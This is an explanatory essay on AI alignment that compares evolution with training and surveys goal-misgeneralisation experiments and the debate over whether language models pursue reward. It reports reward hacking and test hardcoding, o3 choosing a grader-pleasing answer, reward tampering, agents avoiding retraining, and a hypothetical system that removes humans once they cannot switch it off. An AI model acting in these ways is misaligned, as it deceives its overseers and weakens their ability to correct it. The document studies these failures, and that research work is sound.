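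A reader replied in the comments that the breeder and the birds differ in what causes what. The breeder chooses a colour first and then decides who reproduces. In the wild, the state of the trees determines which colour helps a moth survive, and that colour becomes common. Selection favours pale moths in one century and dark ones in another for the same reason, so survival and reproduction seem closer than any colour to what the process optimises.

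Sotala is right about the wording of the premise, since "selection for fitness" would mean that copying well causes an organism to copy well. But the same point applies to training, where reward measures a behaviour's success much as fitness measures a gene's. If it is a mistake to expect people to want fitness, it is also a mistake to expect a network to want reward just because training used it. The corrected argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that a mind need not pursue the quantity that measured its success.

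Sotala argues, though, that the goal X in the third step corresponds to a trait rather than to fitness. Training an AI system to care about human values would then resemble selecting people for caring about their children, which most people do. He takes this as weak evidence that a trained system would keep the values it was trained to have. The comparison holds only if the score depends on caring, but a grader sees what a system does and may reward a good imitation of caring just as highly.

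### Contraception and family size

The second premise relies on contraception being new. In *AGI Ruin*, which Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky writes that people still acted in line with reproductive fitness when they began to farm, and diverged from it later, when a lot of technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Sotala answers that the desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. An infant dies unless someone cares for it for years, so parents have always been able to limit their families. His evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children. It also reports that researchers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia found that 54 of 141 births had ended in infanticide. According to the book, foragers who have to carry their children prefer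 to have few, while farmers want more because they can put children to work.

In Sotala's view, evolution gave people separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, along with many unrelated desires. It also gave them a way of weighing these desires that responds to circumstances. A couple in a modern city who stop at one child may be weighing their desires much as foragers did. Most people still want children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

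This evidence shows that family planning is much older than modern contraceptives, but it doesn't show that family planning used to reduce people's fitness. A woman who can carry only one infant on a long march may raise more children to adulthood by abandoning a second than by trying to keep both. In that case, limiting her family increases the number of her descendants. By contrast, a couple who could easily feed four children but choose to have none will have no descendants.

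The reader who defended the first premise also accepted that people still have the drives that selection gave them. Certain drives spread because they reliably led to surviving offspring, and the same drives lead to fewer in modern conditions, so the argument doesn't require people to have new ones.

This gap worries designers because it does not show under the original conditions. The reader's example is an AI system whose only drive is to make tiny metal squiggles. As long as people can switch it off, it has a reason to keep them happy, so it looks as if it cares about them. Once they cannot, the same drive leads it to get rid of them and make squiggles. The example is hypothetical. Human evolution does not show that training is likely to produce such a drive, but it does explain why years of good behaviour under supervision would be poor evidence against one.

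Sotala agreed with this much. His reply distinguished a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He does not object to the weak version, which claims that a behaviour stops serving its original purpose when circumstances change enough. The strong version claims that human history gives us a strong reason to expect a trained system to depart from its goal almost beyond recognition. He rejects that because people's lives still revolve around food, sex, children and status. The reader answered that the worry about AI had only ever depended on the weak version. They still disagree about how far behaviour would move, and the human case is only one data point.

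### Reward circuits and lifetimes

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, attacks the step from people to trained systems. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, compares the levels at which people and networks store information:

| | In people | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights (the network's parameters) |
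| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations |

Evolution changes the genome, which determines how the brain learns and which experiences count as rewarding. The genome also directly fixes a few behaviours, such as pulling a hand back from a hot stove. People learn nearly everything else during their lives, including, Pope thinks, their values. Their children do not inherit those values genetically and have to learn their own. Gradient descent, however, changes a network's weights directly. Training a network therefore corresponds to a person's lifetime, and evolution corresponds to whatever leads programmers to write one training program instead of another.

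On this account, people's liking for ice cream needs no special explanation. Ancestors who sought out sugar and fat left more offspring, so reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat became common. When a modern child eats ice cream, those circuits respond and she learns to want more. She and her distant ancestors went through separate training runs in different environments; she was not trained on honey and gazelle meat and then moved to a world with ice cream. Two learners with different experiences will usually differ more than one learner does when it moves between two situations. Pope concludes that treating our ancestors' world as our training makes the results of training look less stable than they are.

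He also explains that nobody came to value inclusive fitness itself because nobody had the concept, so selection could not favour reward circuits that attached people's desires to it. Developers are in a better position, because an AI system will presumably learn what human values are before training ends.

The two processes also differ in scale. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution takes one step per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates. Pope argues that to reproduce the human outcome by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective does not include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that designs it, and let it run without supervision. He thinks no sane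 developer would do this.

Pope's distinction between the levels seems right, and it means the human case illustrates a different kind of failure, a wrong score like the one in the nail factory. Selection shaped the reward circuits in one environment, and the circuits then trained people in another. Sweetness was a reasonable measure of good food when the sweetest foods available were fruit and honey, but it became a bad one when factories began making sweets. Developers can make the same mistake if they build a grader from people's judgements of one kind of answer, then keep training against it on answers nobody has judged.

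Pope advises against rewarding an AI system for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model, and nobody knows exactly which actions that model will reward.

Pope agrees with Yudkowsky that training on an objective almost never produces a mind that wants to maximise it. He gives the example of the brain, which is constantly trained to predict what a person will see next, yet people do not sit in dark rooms so that their predictions will always come true. He later softened this example, because some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable the surroundings are. Pope therefore accepts the argument's conclusion if X is the score, but he rejects the further claim that developers cannot foresee or influence what a system comes to want instead.

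### How much the score specifies

Whether developers can instil the drives they intend depends partly on how much guidance they give. *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) is a dialogue in which an optimist and a pessimist argue about this. The optimist says that natural selection responds only to how many copies of a gene there are. It specifies no correct behaviour, so many different drives could increase that number, and people ended up with whichever were easiest to evolve. She argues that developers can give a network billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves far less room for strange drives. She adds that even breeders have produced loyal dogs with much cruder methods.

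The pessimist replies that early humans would have looked like good fitness-maximisers to an outside observer, and that AI systems look helpful because training selected them for looking helpful. The optimist doubts the claim about early humans, because she thinks an intelligent observer could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, not gene frequencies.

Her point about guidance identifies a real difference between training and evolution, but the number of examples alone doesn't settle whether a trained mind misses its target. Even with a billion labelled photographs, the cow detector could still rely on the grass if every cow stood on grass. Detailed guidance rules out drives that produce unwanted behaviour in the examples, but a drive that produces the wanted behaviour there could still produce something else later.

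The optimist's claim about prediction would be more useful to a designer if it were true, because a designer who can predict which drives training will produce can change the training. But the claim is hard to test on humans, since everyone who makes the prediction already knows which drives evolution produced.

### Eight billion people

Another reply is that evolution hit its target. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist. Humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to undermine reproduction, Cannell argues, we would expect to find the ruins of species that became intelligent and then died out, such as cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant. On this view, evolution succeeded because humans have flourished as a species, even though people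 lack an explicit desire for fitness and many have no children.

Critics in the comments objected that Cannell had used the wrong score. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One critic imagined a gene A. Its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy in existence makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Like the genes of the pushy hen, gene A spreads until everyone has it, even if everyone then has fewer offspring than before it appeared. A gene B with the opposite effects would make the species more numerous but would disappear.

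By this standard people do badly, since many knowingly pass up chances to make their genes more common. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, so a gene that ruins its species loses in the end. The critics did not deny this but said that selection within species is far stronger. Their argument is the better one, because the conditions for group selection are rare in nature.

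One point in Cannell's reply, though, does not depend on the choice of score. Minds can bring about a result without aiming at it, and a designer may care more about the result than about their motives. For most of history, people who wanted sex, food and living children kept the species going without knowing about inclusive fitness.

But the good result came from a very large number of people, most of whom could have failed without endangering the species, and from selection that never stopped. Another participant in the same discussion put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. He argued that even if some populations shrink, others with more children will replace them. If the wish for children is partly heritable, it should become more common. This correction takes many generations and happens because some family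 lines die out. Developers who depend on a single powerful system have no large population to average over, and they may not have time for a correction.

### What a single case can support

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that a selection process always produces a mind that wants whatever the process scores. Sotala, Pope and both speakers in Davis's dialogue accept this.

Human evolution cannot establish how often a mind ends up wanting something other than what the process scored, because human-level intelligence evolved only once that we know of. It also doesn't show how much the result depended on luck. A critic quoted in *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worries that similar selection could have produced quite different sets of values, all about equally good for fitness, and that a world arranged to suit one set might be terrible by the standards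 of another. If so, we can infer little from our own values about what a second run would produce. Evolution also had no designer, and so no intended trait to miss. The human case therefore cannot show how well a person who chooses the score can get what she intends, though it can show a gap between what a process scores and what the resulting mind wants.

Individual lives provide far more data than evolution does, because billions of people have grown up in different surroundings and learned different values. Pope considers these lives a better guide to training than evolution. But people's reward circuits are nearly all alike, so their lives mainly show what happens when the surroundings change and the rewards stay the same. A developer also has to choose the rewards. Researchers can vary the rewards and surroundings of artificial agents separately and repeat the training as often as they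 like.

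## Why do trained agents learn a stand-in for the intended goal?

An agent can receive the right reward throughout its training and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is trained to collect a coin that always lies at the end of a video-game level. An agent that heads for the end earns as much as one that looks for the coin, so the reward cannot favour either. Their behaviour differs only when someone moves the coin. If the agent still plays well but runs past the coin to the end of the level, it shows goal misgeneralisation. This means that it stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal.

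### The first experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of trained agents learning a stand-in for the intended goal. They used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, during training, but the researchers placed it randomly in the tests. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

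An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so raw success rates are hard to interpret. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues' second game was a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

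The proxy and the intended goal did not call for exactly the same behaviour in the training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classifies most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately non-distinguishing. In these levels, an agent that values both keys and chests picks up keys slightly too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours.

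Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce this failure, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found it in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. This agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and it earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner program often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner too. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. The agent had never earned reward for following, though a separate training signal had taught it to predict the partner's position.

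Ordinary incompetence lowered the score less. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing usually scores about zero, whereas the competent follower kept collecting penalties.

### Which features does an agent learn to pursue?

When two goals earn the same reward, which one the agent pursues depends on its network and how that network learns. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback. Keys give more frequent feedback because an agent comes across a key before it can open anything.

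Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, even though the reward had never favoured colour over shape.

Two parts of one agent can even learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end wall, and its estimates were highest there whether or not a coin was present. The actor had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall passable, it walked straight through in all 114 trials.

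In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically studied such ties between goals. They trained agents in small mazes to reach a single object, such as a red cross. Because the object was always both red and a cross, agents earned the same reward whether they went to red things or to crosses. The researchers only wanted to predict which features an agent would pursue, so neither goal was the intended one.

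Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals, made by combining three colours with four shapes. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second goal, which could be any red or black object, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

To measure preferences, the researchers placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, in each of 100 attempts. They repeated this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that never appeared in training. They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices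 were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. So Langosco and colleagues' agent, which chose colour over shape, does not necessarily contradict the general finding.

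Training order mattered too. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

### How early training blocks later learning

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on a goal $g$ raises the value of $g$ until it reaches a fixed level, which we can call 1. The value $v(x)$ of any other object or feature $x$ changes according to its similarity to the goal, $K(x,g)$:

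$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v(x) + \bigl(1-v(g)\bigr)\frac{K(x,g)}{K(g,g)}.$$

$K$ also measures how strongly each feature affects learning. In Brown and Young's fitted matrix, a cross has a strength of 8.88, red has 4.52 and a diamond has 3.50. The similarity between red and a cross is −0.41. For a red cross, $K(g,g)$ is therefore $4.52 + 8.88 - 2 \times 0.41 \approx 12.6$. If all values start at zero, training on red crosses gives the cross shape a value of $(8.88-0.41)/12.6 \approx 0.67$ and red the remaining 0.33.

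The same calculation gives the values for other training histories:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Training on red diamonds already gives a red cross a value of $0.56 - 0.14 = 0.42$. The second stage has to add only 0.58, and part of that goes to red, so the cross shape ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.67. Diamonds keep nearly all their value although they are no longer part of the goal.

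If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking. In the same way, a trained agent may learn little about the intended goal if a proxy it learned earlier already leads it to behave correctly.

Brown and Young tested the model on a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. They fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two. The divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. Leaving out the first stage raised the divergence to 0.264. Including both stages but leaving out their order raised it only to 0.202, so order had an effect but explained little of the variation.

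The study used one type of network, one training method and a single random seed for each agent. Its goals also divided neatly into colour and shape, unlike a goal such as honesty. The strength of crosses is unlikely to matter outside these mazes. The finding that earlier training can block later training may apply more widely, because developers also train language models in several stages, but the maze experiments do not establish this.

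### How many distinguishing cases are enough?

Langosco and colleagues varied how often training separates two possible goals in CoinRun, which Brown and Young did not do in their work. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin in the tests, and higher percentages increased that likelihood further.

This is a large effect for a small change in reward. Suppose a fraction $q$ of levels are distinguishing cases and following the proxy loses $d$ points in each. Following the intended goal then earns only $qd$ more points per level on average. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in half the random levels, it loses an average of 5 of the 10 points in those levels, so $d = 5$. With $q = 0.02$, the difference is 0.1 points per level, or 1% of the maximum. Such a small advantage can take a long time to make a rare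 behaviour common, but it was enough in this game.

How much an agent loses by following a proxy matters, as well as how often the proxy and the goal differ. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. In later versions, they placed it randomly within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that goes to the corner first wastes only a few steps when the cheese is nearby, so $d$ stays small even if $q$ is large.

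An agent's own success can also create a situation where pursuing the stand-in no longer serves the intended goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Picking up shields earned no reward, but a shield destroyed any monster that ran into it. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields first was a good policy. When the game ran for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

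The repair was easy because the researchers knew what was missing. In general, designers have to notice which features of the training situations never change, and there are many. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that keeps booking restaurants when its user wants video calls. Minimax regret training automatically searches for revealing situations, namely those in which the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have obtained.

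### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The agent in the key maze learned to treat a means as an end even though its reward was correct. Designers can make a similar mistake by including a means in the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state model in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to show how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do.

The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the final state, where it earns a large reward $M$ and returns to the common state.

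Let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the agent always moves on, an average round takes 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. The agent earns $20 - 1 = 19$ points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible result. Staying in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because it leads to the final state. A full round then earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent that maximises this reward stays there, which is the worst possible result by the designer's real standard.

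In general, if the mistaken reward for the intermediate state is $b$, staying is better when

$$b > \frac{b+\varepsilon M-b(1-\varepsilon)}{1+2\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b > \frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the threshold is just under 0.2, or about 1% of the final reward. The trap depends on how hard it is to reach the final state again. If $\varepsilon$ were 1/15, a round would take only 17 steps and earn about 1.24 per step, so an agent with $b = 1$ would keep moving.

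Agents can learn a stand-in for the intended goal when developers infer a reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

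A common method shows people two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and asks which they prefer. It then assumes that people compared only the rewards within those stretches. If they also considered what would happen next, the learned reward $\hat r$ mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$, which measures the future reward to expect from a state. Apart from a change of scale or a constant,

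$$\hat r = (1-\beta)r + \beta V_*.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how much the two are confused. In the example with $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the intermediate state's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's, so a $\beta$ of just over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, the method can learn the value alone, with no separate term for the true reward. Comparing longer stretches gives a mixture of value and reward.

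Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which would end the game. Its learned reward gave it points for being near the key, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Unlike the agent in the key maze, this agent was doing what it was rewarded for, so more varied levels would not have fixed the problem without a corrected reward.

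### Definitions and borderline cases

Both main definitions of goal misgeneralisation require more than a low score in a new situation. Shah and colleagues first define what it means for a system to be capable of a task: a little extra training or a suitable prompt must be enough to make it do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without such help. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs if, in the test situation, the system

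- is capable of achieving the intended goal,
- does not behave consistently with that goal, and
- behaves consistently with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues use probabilities instead. They take a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and compare two explanations of it. In the first, the system is an agent pursuing one of many possible rewards $R$. In the second, it is a device following one of many possible fixed rules $d$:

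$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability given to each reward or rule before seeing the run. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, this test put the probability of being an agent at 99.99% for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, but at only 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere.

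Both definitions leave important choices open. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and do not specify how much training counts as "a little". Any behaviour is also ideal under some reward, such as one for making exactly those movements, so they look for a non-trivial goal, but they give no precise test of what is trivial. Langosco and colleagues can make such odd rewards improbable through $\eta$, but they admit that a useful $\eta$ is hard to find and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

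It can also be unclear whether the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the request. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. If so, the reward was wrong, and the case is not goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a wrong reward and goal misgeneralisation can occur in the same system.

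### Does the agent really have a goal?

The CoinRun agent may have no goal at all. It may have learned only to keep moving right and jump over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain its behaviour, such as heading for a tall wall. Their test with a passable wall counts against the wall explanation for the actor, but it does not show that the agent represents where it is going.

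Shah and colleagues' definition avoids this objection because it does not require an agent to have an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it. The definition is enough for judging harm already done, since the agent that followed the wrong partner received the same penalties whether it was pursuing a goal or acting out of habit.

The difference between a learned goal and a simple habit matters for predicting what a system will do as it improves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses between them using a learned estimate of reward. If that estimate is systematically wrong, the system will pursue the wrong goal more effectively as its predictions improve. A simple habit, such as always moving right, would not become more dangerous in this way. The paper therefore focuses on internally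 represented goals, including implicit representations that play the same role as an explicit estimate of reward.

The maze experiments provide some evidence against the simplest kind of habit, because an agent that reaches the upper right corner of mazes it has never seen cannot be repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently enough that a few scores could predict most of their choices. But scores can summarise behaviour without corresponding to anything inside the network, and none of these experiments shows that an agent compared possible plans, as Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers do. To show that, researchers would have to find the relevant computation in the network, change it, and check whether the agent pursued a different goal with the same skill.

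## Do language models learn to pursue the reward itself?

The agent that ran past the coin saw only the picture of its game, so it could hardly have learned to pursue the score itself. But developers train language models to predict vast amounts of text before training them by reward, and some of that text explains how developers score language models. A model can therefore store information about its grader that affects what it does. It could then learn to do whatever the grader rewards, as a proxy for what the developer wants.

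### Hacking, seeking and tampering

People often use "reward hacking" for behaviours that need separate names. The term properly covers only unintended solutions, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. Reward-seeking is behaviour that depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward tampering is changing whatever assigns the score, such as by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum score.

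Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a small example of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

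Each of these behaviours can occur without the others:

| Case | Hacking | Seeking | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering who scores it | Yes | No | No |
| A model works out that the grader rewards careful, honest work, and works that way for this reason | No | Yes | No |
| A system takes over its reward button so that nobody can retrain it | No | No | Yes |

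The first two cases follow Højmark and colleagues. The third is Pope's. He calls it power-seeking because the system acts to protect the aims it already has.

Hacking and tampering often overlap in practice. A coding model that edits its test files is hacking, and it is also tampering if those tests determine its reward. The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers had no beliefs, so tampering does not require a model that knows about rewards.

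Reward hacking is common in current models, and asking them to stop has had limited success. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. With the original instructions, 80% of attempts involved reward hacking. The figure was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Rogero does not give the number of attempts, so the rise may be due to chance. The test also does not show whether the model wanted reward or had only picked up habits that reward strengthened.

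### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that training a capable agent with reward does not necessarily make it want reward, as many people who worried about AI at the time expected it would. In the policy gradient, reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action.

Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If none of those thoughts was about reward, the reward does not strengthen any thought about reward.

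Turner then imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions come to depend on rubbish and bins. Later it learns that the button trains it. Turner sees no reason why it should start pressing the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins can predict that less rubbish would then end up there.

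Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected organisms for fitness without producing organisms that want fitness. Selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always goes with it. Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that want reward, the goal or red things would all score the same, so selection would not favour the ones that want reward.

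Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy do not settle whether language models learn to pursue reward either, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner writes that if these proofs applied to people, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it.

A recent case from OpenAI fits his account. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a model with a grader meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but the grader also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of its answers to train later models, and the habit spread to them. Reward strengthened the habit, and this could have happened without the model thinking about its score.

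Turner's argument seems right, and it agrees with what Pope and Sotala say about evolution, but Turner himself describes an exception. If the person eats the pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, reward strengthens that thought too, and she becomes slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. The scope of the argument therefore depends on what an agent is already thinking about when the reward arrives.

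### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than one of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first policy over time. This argument depends on graders being imperfect. If only completed tasks were rewarded, both policies would get the same reward, but Christiano thinks such a close match would be extraordinary. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that a model that learns from human ratings, for example, can almost always do slightly better by working out what will make the person give a high rating.

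Christiano and Turner's disagreement involves two quantities in the equations for how reward changes a policy. Christiano's argument concerns the difference in reward between policies, and Turner's concerns a policy's starting probability. Suppose a grader is right about 95% of training tasks and, in the other 5%, rewards a wrong answer that a model could predict. A policy of completing the task earns 0.95 on average, while a policy of predicting the grader earns 1. If the second policy starts out 100 times less likely than the first, the replicator rule makes them equally likely after $\ln 100 / 0.05 \approx 92$ steps at unit rate. If the second policy starts with zero probability, its probability never grows.

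The example leaves out how an agent's existing aims could affect its own training. Turner thinks that a reflective agent might avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as people avoid drugs they expect to become addicted to. For example, an agent that has learned to want raspberries might avoid a more highly rewarded blueberry because it can see that eating it would make it want blueberries instead. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the larger reward, and would eat the blueberry. Turner replied that people noticed that vices reinforce themselves long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry, and that an agent could similarly avoid the blueberry by predicting how its wants would change.

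Steven Byrnes took a middle position, arguing that an agent might come to want to complete the task, get the reward or both, because the two usually occur together in its first few examples. If it learns to want task completion first and then becomes capable of influencing its situation, it may keep that goal. This resembles the blocking effect in Brown and Young's mazes, except that here the agent may learn the intended goal first, which blocks it from learning the proxy.

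Christiano also thought that people were weak evidence about trained agents, because human brains do a lot besides learn from reward. That seems fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the pizza example. Resolving the dispute required evidence about how language models start out and how further training changes them.

### What Turner changed his mind about

In December 2025, Turner revisited his argument, partly because readers kept asking whether reward hacking had refuted it. He thinks it has not. Hardcoding test answers is an unintended way of earning reward, whereas his argument concerned agents that want the reward signal for its own sake. He still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's aim, and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make a system mainly pursue its reward signal.

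But he withdrew one of his reasons for that prediction. He had argued that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it started early in training, when the agent would not yet know that rewards existed. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning starts. In the example of the two policies, they start with a nonzero probability of predicting the grader.

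Turner now considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models' training text includes many claims that clever AI systems always try to get reward. A model that has learned this stereotype and classifies itself as a clever AI system might try to get reward too.

His main evidence on the other side is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports the view that such models are not naturally inclined to tamper. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because a model can aim for what its grader rewards without tampering with it, as o3 did when it answered 4.

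Turner also set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning, when it must choose between getting more reward and completing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or examples that teach it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it.

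The last condition makes this test stricter than Turner's original definition. In 2022 he called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A model that ignored every user to please an honest grader it hadn't tampered with would meet that definition but could still fail the new test. Christiano had a similar model in mind, so Turner could win his bet without having answered Christiano.

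Turner's reassessment also explains that the question is hard to settle mainly because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

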